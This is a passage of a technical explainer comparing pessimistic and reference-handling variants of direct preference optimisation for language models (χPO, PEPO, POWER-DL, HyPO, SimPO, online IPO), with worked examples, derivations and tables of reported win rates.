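Suppose one response has a probability of one in a million under the dataset's distribution. The learned reward overrates it by 10 and is exact on every other response. On that distribution, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, so the reward looks very accurate. If the trained model produces that response a tenth of the time, the average error becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the most the bound allows for a coefficient of 10,000. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is only about 0.1, too small to offset the spurious reward of 1, whereas a chi-squared penalty would be at least 500.

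### χPO

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), changes one line of DPO. Its derivation repeats DPO's with a different penalty. Write $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before. The new penalty is the average over the reference model of

$$f(\rho) = \tfrac12(\rho-1)^2 + \rho\log\rho$$

where the first term gives the chi-squared divergence and the second the KL divergence. The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism. The KL term is there for a technical reason. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best model may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula that expresses reward through probability then breaks down.

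For the best model under this penalty, the reward of a response equals $\beta f'(\rho)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and $f'(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$. The constant cancels as it did for DPO, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho(y_w)) - \beta\phi(\rho(y_l))\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

χPO replaces DPO's $\log\rho$ with $\phi(\rho)$ and clips each pair's gap to the range $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Once a pair's gap reaches the upper limit, the pair no longer contributes to the gradient, as under the hinge loss.

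The extra $\rho$ hardly matters for a response that has lost probability, but it dominates for one that has gained a lot. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best model under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before, compared with about 9 times under χPO's penalty. A one-in-a-million response can therefore reach about 2% under the KL penalty but stays below one in 100,000 under χPO's.

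Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and a dataset of $n$ pairs. The version here uses $n = 1{,}000$ and β = 0.05. Responses B and C are so rare that about 14% of such datasets contain neither. In those datasets, the labels fit the true rewards equally as well as a mistaken set in which the rewards of B and C are swapped, so training may arrive at the mistaken set by chance.

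| Response | Reference model | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| B | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| D | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average true reward | 0.25 | | | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Both methods assign the same wrong rewards, but in DPO these rewards change which responses the policy produces. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, an effect called likelihood displacement.

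A larger β would largely fix DPO's failure in this example, since DPO gives A a probability of 94% at β = 0.14. Huang and colleagues so add a second prompt, on which a large β prevents DPO from getting the full reward, and prove that no single β works well for both prompts. DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the shortfall therefore requires squaring the amount of data for DPO, but only four times the data for χPO. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example requires a model to change its scores for B and C without training on either, which gradient training would not do if each response had its own parameter. In a language model, though, training on one response does change the scores of others.

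The guarantee for χPO, with β tuned to the comparison model $\pi^*$, is that the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. Without tuning, $C(\pi^*)$ moves outside the square root. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 7 when rewards span a range of 1 and about 3,000 when they span 4.

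The proof needs four assumptions:

- Both responses in every pair are samples from the reference model.

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Without it, no method can find the Nash solution under single-policy coverage, as Huang and colleagues also prove.

- The network can represent the best model under the new penalty.

- No model in the class has a gap above $V_{\max}$ between the implicit rewards of any two responses, whether or not they are in the data.

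The last assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose that both responses in the pair worked through at the start have become less likely, with log-ratios of −2 and −12. DPO's gap is 1.00 and χPO's is 1.01, so the new loss is barely affected by the fall in probability or by where the lost probability went. The limit $V_{\max}$ rules out a large move to rare, unseen responses, but the clip enforces it only on pairs in the dataset.

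To test the method, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries with three random seeds per setting. GPT-4o judged the final checkpoints:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a small β or a long run. It isn't immune, since it lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. Nor does it clearly reach a higher peak. The best settings of the two methods differ by 0.7 points, which is within the error. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β, so some of its advantage in the table comes from stronger regularisation, which DPO could get from a larger β. In their own summarisation runs at β = 0.01, Nguyen and colleagues found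 that χPO was the only earlier remedy that avoided the decline.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy adds a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred response:

$$-\log\sigma(u) \;-\; \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the added supervised loss increases when probability moves to responses outside the dataset. In the earlier example with three responses, a model that gave the first two a probability of 0.5 each had the same DPO loss as one that gave them 0.005 each. The supervised loss is 0.69 for the first model and 5.3 for the second.

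Liu and colleagues (2024) gave this combination a theoretical basis. They start from a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses a reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline, but incurs a penalty for contradicting the preference labels. A policy that relies on a response the data cover poorly does badly, because the adversary can lower that response's reward without penalty. The solution of this game has a single-policy guarantee.

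Nobody can solve the game directly for a language model, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order and let the adversary move first. The best reply to each reward function then has the closed form that DPO uses, and the problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on samples from the baseline. The baseline is usually the preferred responses.

Reversing the order is safe only if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two of them also belongs to the set. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks do not meet this condition, since averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of that size can produce. In their example with four responses, when the adversary can choose only between the true rewards and the mistaken ones, the objective has the same value for both, and choosing the mistaken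 ones leads to the bad policy in the table. The supervised term doesn't help, because it is also the same for both. If the adversary could also choose their average, B and C would each have a reward of 0.5, no better than A, and the model would give A a probability of more than 99%.

The objection removes the guarantee, and experiments have given mixed results on whether the supervised term helps in practice. The term prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety training. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs at β = 0.01, it did not stop the decline, and on HH dataset conversations it lowered the win rate judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 71.1% to 66.5%.

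### PEPO

χPO treats a response as uncertain when the reference model rarely writes it. That is a poor guide if the responses came from somewhere else. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains the work of many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), by Barla and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between several trained models instead.

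PEPO divides the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains one model on each with a DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(u+\lambda)$, where a small positive λ slightly reduces the gap needed for a given prediction. The models share one frozen network and differ only in small LoRA matrices, so each extra model adds roughly 1% to the parameters. To generate text, PEPO puts the models' implicit rewards on a common scale, takes the lowest probability that any model gives each response, and rescales the results to sum to one.

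Two members and three responses are enough to show the effect, leaving out the adjustment of scale:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Averaging the two would have given B a probability of about 0.2. If the data contained little information about B, its probability in each member depends on chance features of that member's training set, so a high value in one is unlikely to recur in the other. This reasoning can fail because all members start from the same network and may generalise in the same wrong direction, as when training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". In that case, agreement between members would not show that the data support the response.

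PEPO can sample responses without calculating the lowest probability for every possible response, which would be impossible. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the table, it would always accept A from member 1 and would accept B one time in 40. A faster version applies the minimum to each token as the model writes.

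Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee that requires no knowledge of $\mu$, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses in which each probability can change independently. The guarantee requires a dataset that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of no practical use for language. It also requires an impractical number of ensemble members. For one prompt with 20 responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives 32, whereas three worked best in their simulation of that size. Adding members makes the minimum across them more pessimistic but leaves less data to train each one.

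In the main experiments, they trained several models on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. A 70B Llama model compared each epoch's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They report this for every base model they tried. The largest, Yi-34B, is more than four times the size of the models in the studies described earlier. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when it used three members for Llama and two for the 7B models. The 7B models did worse with more than two members.

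Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss would not have solved the problem, because checkpoints with better win rates had higher validation losses. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an option. That goes too far, since a trainer can measure win rates at saved checkpoints, and their own comparison of the three pessimistic methods uses each one's best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
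|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each figure comes from one training run, so the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points cover variation between prompts but not between runs. The supervised baseline may also be weaker than it could be, because the supervised term had a weight of only 0.005 and was applied to rejected responses as well as preferred ones, as an estimate of the data's distribution.

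Part of PEPO's lead may come simply from combining models, since ensembles often beat their members without any pessimism. Barla and colleagues also tried a softer rule that takes the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. Their theory sets η to $\sqrt{L-1}$, which is at least 1, but 0.1 worked better in practice. At that value the rule is close to a plain average. Comparing PEPO with a plain average would show how much the pessimism contributes.

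PEPO is slower to use than a single model. With the token-by-token version, generating and judging the 805 answers took about 1.25 hours on an A100 GPU. Exact sampling took about 80 hours, because the members agreed less after each epoch and PEPO rejected nearly every draft. The softer rule cut this to about 4 hours. Training four members in parallel on four GPUs took 0.9 hours per epoch, against 3.6 hours for one model on all the data.

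PEPO also produces a rule for combining models rather than a set of weights, so it suits the last step of post-training but cannot provide the starting point for a further step.

### Importance weights, distilled rewards and moving labels

**IS-DAAs** (importance-sampled direct alignment algorithms) keep the original loss but reweight the pairs. DPO averages over responses that the reference model wrote, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over responses that the current model writes. Multiplying the loss on each pair by

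$$w = \min\big(\rho(y_w)\,\rho(y_l),\; \epsilon\big)$$

turns the first average into the second, apart from the cap $\epsilon$, which stops a few pairs from dominating. In the pair from the start, with log-ratios of +4 and −6, the weight is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. If both responses have fallen, to −2 and −12, it is less than one in a million, so training on the pair has in effect stopped. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that the ratios shrink as training goes on and compare the result to early stopping.

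At β = 0.01 on Reddit summaries, the DPO version settled at a KL divergence of about 30 and its win rate did not decline. On HH, it won 84.6% of comparisons according to the reward model and 74.0% according to GPT-4, about 3 points more than DPO on each. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 6.3%, slightly behind χPO at 6.9%. Reweighting can slow the drift away from the data, but it adds no evidence about responses missing from the data.

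**Reward-model distillation**, which sets a separate target gap for each pair, can also widen coverage without new human labels, because the reward model can score responses that no rater has compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation is equivalent to RLHF if the responses are diverse enough. The protection is then limited by the quality of the reward model.

Their pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one. This is equivalent to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. Pessimism did not always help in the summarisation tests described earlier, since the version with a single reward model did best when longer summaries won most of the comparisons.

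**POWER-DL**, by Rashidinejad and Tian, addresses two errors that chance can cause when data are sparse. A poor response with few labels may happen to win and gain too much probability, or a good one may happen to lose and be suppressed. Neither is rare, since the worse of two responses wins 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses in which DPO, IPO and χPO all have at least a 10% chance of overrating a poor response. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, because the data in their example do not come from the reference model.

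The POWER part guards against lucky wins with an adversary like Liu and colleagues', but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. In practice, the loss divides each log-probability by the length of the response, adds a supervised term and leaves out the reference model. POWER has a single-policy guarantee for the adversarial game, but deriving the loss from the game again requires conditions on the set of reward functions.

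POWER alone still suppresses good responses that lose by chance. The DL part, for dynamic labels, deals with these by letting the labels change during training. For a pair with one label, the label $l$ starts at 1 and moves towards the model's current prediction $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the model's score gap:

$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\sigma(d)$$

Meanwhile, the model's prediction moves towards the label at a speed proportional to how often the pair appears. The model therefore learns the preference in common pairs, but for rare pairs the label moves to the model's prediction first, and the prediction barely changes. Nearly every pair in language data appears only once, so the method has to rely on similar pairs in place of repeats.

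### What each method assumes about the data

Rashidinejad and Tian tested most of these methods on Llama-3-8B with two kinds of data. The first kind came from existing datasets of responses written by other models. For the second, the starting model wrote the responses and a reward model chose the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, like POWER, divides by length and has no reference model.

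| Method | HelpSteer2, others' responses | UltraFeedback, others' responses | HelpSteer2 prompts, own responses | UltraFeedback prompts, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
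| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO trailed DPO by 7 to 9 points on other models' responses and matched or slightly beat it on the model's own. This is what its assumption about the source of the data would predict, though the starting models also differed between the two settings. POWER-DL led throughout, but SimPO's scores suggest that dividing by length accounts for some of the gain on other models' responses.

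A simulation by Barla and colleagues isolates the cause. The best of three responses made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.00025. A model that always writes this response has a coverage coefficient of 1.08 when measured against the data and 4,000 when measured against the reference model. χPO uses the second figure, so it penalised this response despite its prevalence in the data and chose a worse one, while PEPO chose the best one. When the reference model matched the data, both methods beat DPO.

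| Method | Permitted source of the responses | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | The reference model | Bounded implicit rewards for all responses |
| DPO with supervised loss | Any source that covers a known baseline | Convex set of reward functions |
| IS-DAAs | The reference model | No coverage guarantee |
| Reward-model distillation | Any sufficiently diverse source | At least one good reward model |
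| POWER-DL | Any source that covers a good policy | Regularity conditions on the reward functions |
| PEPO | Any source, even an unknown one | Finite table of prompts and responses |

Barla and colleagues call it an open problem to find a DPO-like method that has a single-policy guarantee, works for general networks and needs no knowledge of the data's source. They do not discuss POWER, which comes close to meeting these requirements if its conditions on the reward functions hold.

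For a dataset of mixed or unknown origin, PEPO and POWER-DL are better supported. χPO is the easier change when the reference model wrote the responses. A trainer who is unsure whether it did can compare the reference model's average log-probability per token on the dataset's responses with its average on its own samples. If the dataset's average is much lower, the responses came from elsewhere, and χPO and IS-DAAs are no longer justified unless the trainer has the reference model write new pairs for labelling.

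## Updating the reference model and the comparisons

Pairs generated by the reference model are representative of the trained model's responses only at the start of training. As the model's responses change, the labels cover fewer of them. The reference model also goes out of date. DPO measures every change from the same starting point, so a pair gets less weight once the model has improved on the reference for that pair, even if the rejected response is still more probable than the preferred one.

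### One pair under three treatments of the reference

In the pair worked through at the start, with β = 0.1, the preferred response initially trailed the rejected one by 15 in log-probability. By the time the gap had narrowed to 5, the update had lost nearly half its weight, although the model still favoured the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this problem premature satisfaction.

One remedy is to copy the trained model into the reference partway through training, which sets the gap back to zero. Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), keeps the reference model but ignores it on pairs where it favours the rejected response. Write $\Delta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. HyPO's loss is

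$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

For this pair, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −15, so HyPO replaces it with 0. The table gives the factor that scales the update as the trained model improves:

| Δ under the trained model | DPO | DPO, reference reset at −5 | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| −5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
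| 0 (equally probable) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| +15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The contrast is sharper in Yuan and colleagues' own example, where β = 1, the reference value is −3 and the trained value is −1. The factor is 0.12 under DPO and 0.73 under HyPO.

Stronger updates also move the model further from the reference. Reducing the loss on the pair in the table to 0.313 requires the log-probability of the preferred response to rise by 10 relative to that of the rejected one under DPO, and by 25 under HyPO.

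### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of moving the reference, which they call trust-region methods. A hard update copies the trained model's weights into the reference every τ steps (τ here is an interval, not a name for β). A soft update mixes the two sets of weights after every step:

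$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

At α = 0.6, their usual setting for Pythia models, the reference lags the trained model by less than one step on average. The reward gap should then stay close to zero, so every pair keeps nearly its full weight, and the learning rate and number of steps are the main limits on how far the model moves from its starting point.

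They expected this to reduce over-optimisation because of the shape of the loss. The curvature of the logistic loss is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.02 at a gap of 4. They suggest that if early training lowers the probability of both responses, the flattening loss makes this hard to reverse, and that resetting the gap restores the curvature. They ran Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, which uses a small tree of actions, 100 times. DPO moved probability to paths outside the data, while both kinds of update reduced the probability of those paths. This supports updating the reference model, but not necessarily the curvature explanation.

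There is also a reason to expect the opposite. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets the reference after each stage of training on images and text. By its derivation, the final model after $N$ stages approximates

$$\pi_N \propto \pi_0\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward learned in stage $t$. If every stage teaches the same reward, four stages at β = 0.1 allow as much movement as one stage at β = 0.025. Moving the reference therefore loosens the constraint, and the method helps only if the extra movement goes in a better direction.

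Gorbatovski and colleagues' measurements suggest that updating the reference model during training, as trust-region methods do, reduces over-optimisation. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dataset at several values of β, and GPT-4 scored its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and harmlessness. Ordinary and trust-region training scored about the same at a low KL divergence. At higher divergences, the ordinary methods' scores fell earlier, and the trust-region versions reached a higher peak.

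Head-to-head results were less consistent. On Reddit summaries, DPO with hard updates beat ordinary DPO 49.4% to 41.0% with the 6.9B model but lost 42.0% to 45.6% with the 12B model (the rest were ties). Soft updates lost on both datasets at 6.9B. The gains were larger for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, where hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the ordinary methods' scores from another paper instead of running those methods alongside their own. Yuan and colleagues ran both versions of DPO and found a gain of 7.5 points.

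The best update interval also varied, from 512 steps with Pythia to 32 with Llama. An epoch of UltraFeedback at a batch size of 128 has fewer than 500 steps, so an interval of 512 would never update the reference model.

### Dropping the reference

The paper from which those baseline scores came proposes removing the reference altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token and require the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

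$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Settings of 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ worked well. The argument for dropping the reference model is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, so training should rank responses by those probabilities rather than by their ratios to a reference model's, which often give a different ranking.

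Dividing by length matters because long texts have low total log-probabilities. Without the division, the model has to inflate the probability of long responses whenever they are preferred, and in Meng and colleagues' tests it then wrote longer but worse answers. However, if the preferred response in the pair above has 40 tokens and the rejected one 30, their average log-probabilities per token partway through training are −1.4 and −1.7. SimPO therefore scores the preferred response higher, although the rejected one is still far more probable as a whole. This makes the per-token average only a rough guide to what a model will write.

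SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. It is also one of the few methods in this area with evidence from human judgements. Training Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and made it the highest-ranked model there with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The SimPO loss does not penalise movement away from the starting model, yet Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and language models' general resistance to forgetting.

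### Whether to keep a reference

Yuan and colleagues compared all three approaches on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the rows marked "base", they first fine-tuned a raw pretrained model on conversations.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Trust-region DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
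| Llama-3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

HyPO leads in every row, but this version also uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and a fixed margin like SimPO's. Full HyPO averaged 41.0% across length-adjusted and raw win rates for the two Llama models. Without the two additions it averaged 36.8%, compared with 32.1% for DPO, 36.5% for SimPO and 37.9% for trust-region DPO. Ignoring the reference when it is unhelpful therefore improves on DPO by nearly 5 points, about as much as removing the reference, as SimPO does, or updating it, as trust-region DPO does.

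A closer comparison, with identical settings and the same starting model, also favoured HyPO. It beat DPO in 55.9% of comparisons, and the share of pairs on which the preferred response was the more probable one rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, HyPO's rule did much worse than CPO. HyPO also follows the label whenever the reference model ranks the two responses the other way. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error if the label is wrong.

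Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that keeping one doubles the memory and forward passes required, but it also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models trained without the KL constraint degenerated badly.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) warned about reference-free training. They showed that SimPO's loss, apart from its margin and division by length, follows from an RLHF objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. This amounts to using a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability, which offers no guidance about what sensible text looks like.

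Çağatan and Akgün then trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries by reinforcement learning with that bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimised at both learning rates they tried and never beat its starting point, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten or more times higher. The 1B model was stable at a low learning rate, but it did equally well without the bonus. They ran each setting only once, and their 6.9B model behaved more like the 1B than the 2.8B, so chance may explain part of the pattern. They did not test SimPO itself, and they suggest that its fixed dataset and margin provide some of the restraint that a reference would. A reference therefore seems less necessary in a short run on fixed data than in training that keeps sampling new responses.

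### Sampling new comparisons

The alternative to fixed data is a loop:

1. The current model writes two or more responses to each prompt.

2. A labeller compares them.

3. Training updates the model on the new pairs, and the loop starts again.

Online training repeats the loop at every step, while iterative training completes a whole round on each batch of data. Reweighting old pairs only reduces the influence of responses that the model no longer writes.

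Human labels at every step would be too expensive, so Guo and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose the better response. Their method, online AI feedback, works with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). The choice doesn't record how strongly the response is preferred, information that rounding also removed in GDPO's online test. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reward scores from the AI labeller instead. These scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did, and a model trained on them outperformed one trained with online AI feedback.

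Online sampling also changes where the IPO loss is stationary. Calandriello and colleagues proved that when the current model generates both responses, the loss is stationary only at the Nash solution of the game with a KL penalty. This is not generally true of DPO. In their summarisation tests with a 770-million-parameter model, online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO, as judged by PaLM 2. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the current and reference models, did about as well as online IPO.

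### Why online training does better

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters and labelled four datasets. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model on those labels with the IPO loss. Online runs used the same loss but sampled new responses, which were labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same labelled data. Both kinds of run therefore relied on the same simulated human labels.

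Win rates rose and then fell with the KL divergence in both cases, but the online runs reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and for conversations from Chatbot Arena. The researchers tuned the offline runs more heavily, so tuning does not explain it. They tested five other explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
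|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the online data, shuffled | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Offline responses are poor | Train offline on responses from the final online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline models classify preferences less accurately | Compare accuracy with win rate | Almost no relationship |
| Losses that push a rejected response down are at fault | Train only on the winner of each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
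| The models are too small | Use models of 3B and 11B | Gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffled the online data. Training on these data in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and a little shuffling did no harm. Complete shuffling removed most of the advantage, even though the responses and labels were the same. The advantage therefore depended mostly on training on each pair while the model was still likely to write something similar. In the runs that trained only on winning responses, shuffled data did about as well as online training, so coverage mattered more there.

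The accuracy results are another case of objective mismatch. Offline training raised accuracy on the original pairs to 60–70%, but the online models wrote better responses even though their accuracy stayed at around 50% or below.

Tang and colleagues also improved offline training with fewer resources by having the starting model write at least one response in each pair. Pairs from two later stages of an online run gave worse results, despite their higher quality. The experiments used small models of an older type and no human judges, but the finding agrees with χPO's better performance on a model's own responses.

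Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a simple iterative version of DPO on an 8B Llama model. In the first round, they replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the best of several samples from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. In the second, they sampled from the newly trained model and made it the reference. The first-round model won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The second-round model won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. Given the first two win rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict about 55% for the third, so the differences are probably noisy.

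Their theory gives a reason to pick the best of several samples. In a simplified linear model, doing so strengthens the gradient, most of all when the model is still far from the right answer. However, their experiment combines two separate improvements, fresh sampling and better sampling.

### Labellers go out of date too

Online training gives the language model fresh data, but the labeller's training data still becomes stale. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the labeller was a small preference model, which became less accurate as the language model's responses became less like those it had trained on, though it remained more accurate than the trained models' implicit rewards. This decline partly explains why the online curves also turn down. Gao and colleagues found the same over-optimisation in RLHF. A larger labeller should delay the peak, and so should retraining the labeller on fresh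 human judgements of the current model's responses, although these experiments didn't test retraining.

Repeated rounds carry a further risk even when every label is right. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses iterative IPO, in which each round's model supplies the samples and part of the reference for the next round. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, that 60% of raters prefer A, that the original model produces each half of the time, and that β = 0.1. The average win rates of A and B always differ by 0.1, so each round sets the log-odds of A to the reference's log-odds plus 0.1/β, or 1.

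| Reference in each round | A after 1 round | A after 5 rounds | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Equal mixture of original and latest models | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Latest model | 73% | 99.3% | 100% |

With a fully refreshed reference, the model eventually always gives the response that is preferred 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens whenever preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking. The outcome depends on the preferences and the update settings, and hardly at all on the starting model, so the process amplifies lasting preferences more than chance results from the first round. Those lasting preferences can include a labeller's bias. If the bias favours one format by 52% to 48%, the same arithmetic gives that format a 98% share after 20 rounds.

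The same dynamics look like success in Kim and colleagues' linear model. The model converges on the right answer, and its output loses all variety, which is harmless only because the task has a single right answer.

Preference cycles cause a different failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70% to 30%, and all samples come from the current model. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the model converges over repeated rounds at β = 0.2 with a fixed reference. It instead oscillates around the Nash solution if β falls below about 0.12, or if the latest model has a weight of 0.9 in the reference.

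Chen and colleagues tested how common these failures are by using HelpSteer ratings to build preference tables for sets of four responses, then simulating 3,000 rounds on each table. Refreshing the reference more heavily and using a smaller β led to more oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and less variety in the 4,924 consistent ones. They trained no language models, and they created some of the cycles themselves by comparing different pairs on different qualities. Real training also runs for far fewer rounds. Still, their recommendations take little effort to follow. They suggest keeping some weight on the original reference, mixing in older data and avoiding a very small β.

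### Settings in published recipes

Research groups that publish recipes for open-weight models differ on most of these choices. For models that already follow instructions, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. Gorbatovski and colleagues sampled eight. Both groups generated the pairs once, before training, so the data matched the model only at the start. Replacing the ranking model with a stronger reward model improved SimPO's results considerably, which suggests that the labeller deserves as much attention as the loss.

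Kim and colleagues' 2025 recipe starts from the supervised version of Tülu 3, updates only the preferred responses and resets the reference model between rounds. Yuan and colleagues' 2026 recipe trains for a single epoch on about 61,000 pairs, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶. It uses the model already trained with SimPO as the reference throughout, and does not divide by length because the results were too sensitive to the settings this requires.
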